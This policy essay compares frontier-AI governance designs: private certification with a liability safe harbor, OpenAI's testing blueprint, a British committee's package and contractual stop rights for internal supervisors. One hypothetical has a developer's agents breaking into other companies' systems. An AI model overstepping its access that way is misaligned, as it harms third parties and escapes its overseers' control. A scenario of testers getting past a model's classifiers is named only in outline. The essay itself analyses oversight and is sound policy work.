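If a developer may go ahead once it has shown that it controls its system, someone has to judge the evidence and someone has to bear the cost if that judgement is wrong. Recent proposals would assign the judgement to a private certifier, a government tester, a regulator that can halt a release, or a supervisor working inside the developer's offices.

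### A certificate in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies, but developers could choose whether to take part. Those that did would get a safe harbor (conditional protection from liability) against tort claims over harm that users do with their models.

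The certifier would look at the whole company, including models the company uses only internally. Ball hopes this would encourage developers to check their training data for security problems, make their safeguards harder to jailbreak, and watch for illicit requests. Several certifiers could compete, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking, because he thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He takes no position on which certifier's approach would be best.

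If a criminal misused a certified model, the victim could sue the criminal but not the developer. The protection wouldn't cover a model that misbehaved without a user's help, so Hugging Face could presumably still have sued OpenAI. A developer without a certificate could release its model anyway and face the same lawsuits as it does now.

A safe harbor is worth only as much to a developer as the liability it removes. Suppose users of a model would do $80 million of expected harm, and the certifier requires $30 million of safeguards that would halve it. Without a safe harbor, the safeguards save the developer money only if it has more than a 75% chance of having to pay for the harm. With a safe harbor, they remove its liability for the full $80 million, so they save it money if that chance is above 37.5%. The safe harbor therefore makes the developer more careful only if the chance is between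 37.5% and 75%. Above that range, the developer would have bought the safeguards anyway, and below it, the developer wouldn't seek certification.

The safe harbor can also remove a developer's reason to take precautions that the certifier hasn't thought to require. Suppose the developer has a 50% chance of having to pay for harm, and one such precaution would cost $5 million and prevent $20 million of harm. Adopting it would cut expected liability by $10 million for a developer that victims could sue, but a certified developer would save nothing.

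In this example, society would be slightly better off without the safe harbor. The developer would skip the $30 million safeguards and adopt the cheap precaution, for a net gain of $15 million, compared with $10 million from the certified safeguards alone. If the certifier required both, the gain would be $25 million. So the scheme depends on standards that keep up with the models, and Ball expects competing private bodies to do this better than a government would. The scheme also leaves victims with nobody to sue but the criminal, unless the law combines the certificate with something like compulsory insurance.

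### Testing without a veto

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) goes through it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, developers would have to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examine their frontier models before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the results. An outside auditor would also check each large developer once a year.

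The developer would therefore still make the decision, and lawsuits would be the main consequence of a bad one. OpenAI accepts liability for severe harms and doesn't ask for a blanket safe harbor. Khan considers this commitment the hardest part of the blueprint to interpret, because OpenAI states it as a single principle and never defines "severe risk". Such definitions can take years to settle. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents it covered.

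Testing can be useful even without the power to veto a release. A bad result might put off customers and insurers if they learned of it, and it could help a court conclude that the developer knew about the danger.

A larger problem is that the blueprint would override state laws on the same risks, and Congress could do this as soon as it passed the bill. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and Khan warns that state laws such as SB 53 could disappear well before the federal system worked.

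Other developers have proposed stronger rules. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic suggested a testing system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed. (Two days later the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under a different power.) In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for discussion of whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. All three companies can afford a testing programme more easily than a start-up can. Khan compares the tests and audits to a tollbooth that a small company reaches just as it tries to join the frontier.

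### The British committee's package

In Britain, AISI can test a new model only if the developer cooperates, and it has no power to act on what it finds. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons committee report, lists this among ten gaps in the country's rules.

The committee wants statutory access to models, independent checks of developers' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and compulsory incident reporting. It also wants controls on internal deployment, protection for whistleblowers, better routes to compensation, and a power to restrict or halt a model. Irreversible releases, such as open weights, would need stronger safeguards. The government, answerable to Parliament, would decide how much risk is acceptable.

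Unlike the other two plans, this one includes monitoring, liability and a hard access limit. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, as the committee acknowledges. Even if Britain stopped a company from offering a model to British customers, it couldn't stop someone abroad from using that model to attack a British hospital.

California may soon consider something similar. On 18 November, the day the committee published its report, Governor Newsom released recommendations for independent testing at every stage of a model's life and for a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

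The British government has been more cautious. In a written answer in September, a minister said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government also rejected a ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and peers supported (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). But it didn't rule out stricter rules. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

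The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a weakness in regulating AI where people use it. Developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and are less able to spot or prevent problems. A hospital might then be liable for a fault in a model it cannot inspect.

By 30 November the government's tone had changed. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In the transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he sets out four principles: people must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly, independent experts must check their work, and AI should do good. He also said developers should focus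 on getting models to good actors and keeping them from bad ones, which sounds much like vetted access.

These principles have much in common with the committee's package, but they don't specify who could legally halt a model or who would compensate victims. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants common international standards before it introduces a domestic AI law. It plans to seek them when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Such standards might eventually solve the committee's problem with foreign developers, but Britain would have no dedicated AI law in the meantime.

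### One model under three designs

Suppose an American developer plans to launch a model in the United States and Britain in three weeks. Late tests show that the model can take over the software that controls water treatment plants. The developer's classifiers stop most attempts, but testers still get past them about one time in 20.

Under Ball's scheme, the certifier decides whether that is good enough. If it is, the developer launches with legal protection. If not, the developer can improve the classifiers, launch without protection, or look for a more lenient certifier.

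Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI tests the model, perhaps using classified knowledge of how real plants work. If it finds an easier way past the classifiers, the developer can fix the problem or launch anyway and risk losing in court. But if the tests take five weeks and the deadline is three weeks, the developer can launch with no finding against it, and its lawyers can later tell a jury that the government raised no objection.

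Under the British committee's package, the developer must produce evidence that the model is safe, and an independent party checks that evidence. If the evidence isn't good enough, the government can keep the model off the British market until the safeguards improve.

Two months after launch, a criminal gets past the classifiers and contaminates a town's water, making hundreds of people ill.

| | Ball's certificates | OpenAI's blueprint | British committee's package |
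|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the launch? | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless the government halts it |
| What if the checks go badly? | It can launch without protection | It can launch | It can't launch in Britain |
| Can the victims sue the developer? | Not if it has a certificate | Yes, but the standard is unclear | Yes, and the committee wants better routes to compensation |
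| What is most likely to go wrong? | The certifier is too lenient | The tests finish late, or the developer ignores them | The criminal uses the model from another country |

For an attack of this size, OpenAI's blueprint might work fairly well. The developer could probably afford the claims, so a bad test result would give it a strong reason to wait. If the attack could kill 100,000 people, the developer couldn't pay the claims, and only the power to halt the launch would add much protection. Using that power would also do the most damage if the late tests were wrong and the model was harmless.

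### A stop written into a contract

Developers could agree to outside control without waiting for a law. *Who Can Say No?* proposes an independent team inside each frontier developer, with the same access as an employee and a contractual right to stop three things: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and letting agents work outside a closed test environment. (Three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review.)

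In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but neither described giving an outsider the power to stop work. Under the proposed contract, a supervisor with a concern would first go to a named senior manager, then to the board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. All the developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisors' salaries, so no developer could punish its supervisor by withholding money. The right to stop work would take effect only once enough developers had signed, because otherwise the first to sign might fall behind.

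A developer that stood to lose years of work could still withdraw, restructure or move the project to another country, so *Who Can Say No?* treats the contract as a step towards a law. In the meantime, it suggests that insurers, cloud companies and customers refuse to deal with developers that leave.

*Who Can Say No?* describes a precedent from banking. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house inspected its member banks and suspended or expelled any that failed inspection. A bank that lost its membership also lost a convenient way to settle payments with other banks, but AI developers don't need each other in the same way. Competition law may be another obstacle. Ball notes that developers can risk breaking it just by sharing safety information, so an agreement about when to halt work would need legal care.

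### When an honest report becomes evidence

All four designs work better when developers admit problems, but an admission can help someone sue them. A report that staff noticed a warning and ignored it gives a plaintiff almost everything needed to prove carelessness. So the fear of lawsuits that Ramakrishnan describes can lead developers to report problems vaguely, as well as to avoid investigating them.

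Suppose a developer discovers that its agents have broken into other companies' systems, and nobody outside knows. If it reports the break-ins, it expects to pay $100 million in damages. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the break-ins come out anyway, so its expected damages are $20 million. A fine for hiding them would have to reach $400 million, on top of damages, before silence cost as much as reporting, but the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

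Protecting whistleblowers would help. If that raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of $100 million would be enough.

Legislators could also bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, while still letting them demand the underlying logs and question witnesses. If this cut the expected damages after a report to $30 million, a $50 million fine would be enough, even with only a 20% chance of discovery. Victims would also gain, because they could expect $30 million from a developer that reported, compared with $20 million from one that did not. But they would lose if the developer would have reported without the protection. The protection should cover only the report, not the harm it describes, or a developer could escape liability for the harm by reporting it.

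Individual employees face a similar choice. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that a named person answer for each important decision, but warns that people with too much at stake choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. It therefore recommends judging the person on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not on the outcome. The supervisor would keep the names of staff who objected out of the public record. The proposal seems sensible, although a person whose decision led to a disaster will probably still be blamed for it.

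### Starting and ending a temporary limit

The June export controls came with no published test for when to impose them and no end date. Stock exchanges handle emergencies better because they decide in advance how large a price move will halt trading, so nobody has to invent a rule during a panic.

For a frontier model, the trigger for access limits could be a serious incident, a universal jailbreak or a high score on a test of dangerous ability. All of these are open to dispute. A low threshold would interrupt a lot of harmless work, and a high one would leave some dangerous models unrestricted.

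*Who Can Say No?* also suggests monitoring for unfinished safety checks. Each developer would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. It would also state in advance which checks must be complete before it takes the next step. A developer that started training a new model while serious questions about the last one remained open would build up "review debt". The two times don't measure safety, because a long review can still be a poor one. But officials can establish that a check is unfinished much more easily than they can predict a catastrophe.

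Limits should usually expire unless someone renews them, which puts the burden on whoever wants them to continue. For example, a single official might impose a limit for 14 days, after which an independent panel would have to approve each further 30 days and publish its reasons. For limits on hacking skills, the panel should also ask whether an open model has caught up. For publishing weights, it makes more sense to keep the limit until someone lifts it, since a developer can't undo publication.

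An appeal must go to someone other than the official who imposed the limit, and it must be quick, since a month-long appeal is no use against a two-week stop. *Who Can Say No?* also proposes recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

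### Captured or overwhelmed

Critics of regulation worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Ball's scheme looks especially vulnerable to this, because developers choose their certifier and the certifiers need clients. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron and approved its accounts before both collapsed. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

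Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and government oversight might catch a certifier that approved everyone. Because certifiers compete, one bad certifier wouldn't compromise the whole system. But the safe harbor makes capture more dangerous, because it blocks the lawsuits over misuse that might have exposed a careless certifier. A better version might let the certificate count as evidence of reasonable care while leaving the final decision to a court.

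A public agency avoids the conflict over fees but still depends on developers for access and expertise. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint has CAISI develop its tests with the companies it will test, and that whoever knows the most about the technology can keep influencing standards that change often. She would have the agency consult the public and give reasons when it changes binding rules. A waiting period before supervisors can take jobs with developers would also help, but it could deter some of the few people who can do the work.

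The agency also needs enough staff to do the testing. If five developers each released a frontier model every two months, there would be 30 a year. If each test took a team six weeks, and each team worked 45 weeks a year, the agency would need four teams with no time to spare. Khan thinks the government could manage the testing itself while there are only about five frontier developers, and that this might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Microsoft says governments can save time by building on companies' existing methods while keeping authority over the requirements. That would help a small agency but make it more dependent on developers.

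If the agency runs late under OpenAI's blueprint, a dangerous model can go on sale before anyone has finished testing it. If release instead requires the agency's approval, delays hold up harmless models and put officials under pressure to approve them without proper review. A law could set the default by danger, letting most models go ahead when the agency misses its deadline but holding back any model that has already crossed a published danger threshold.
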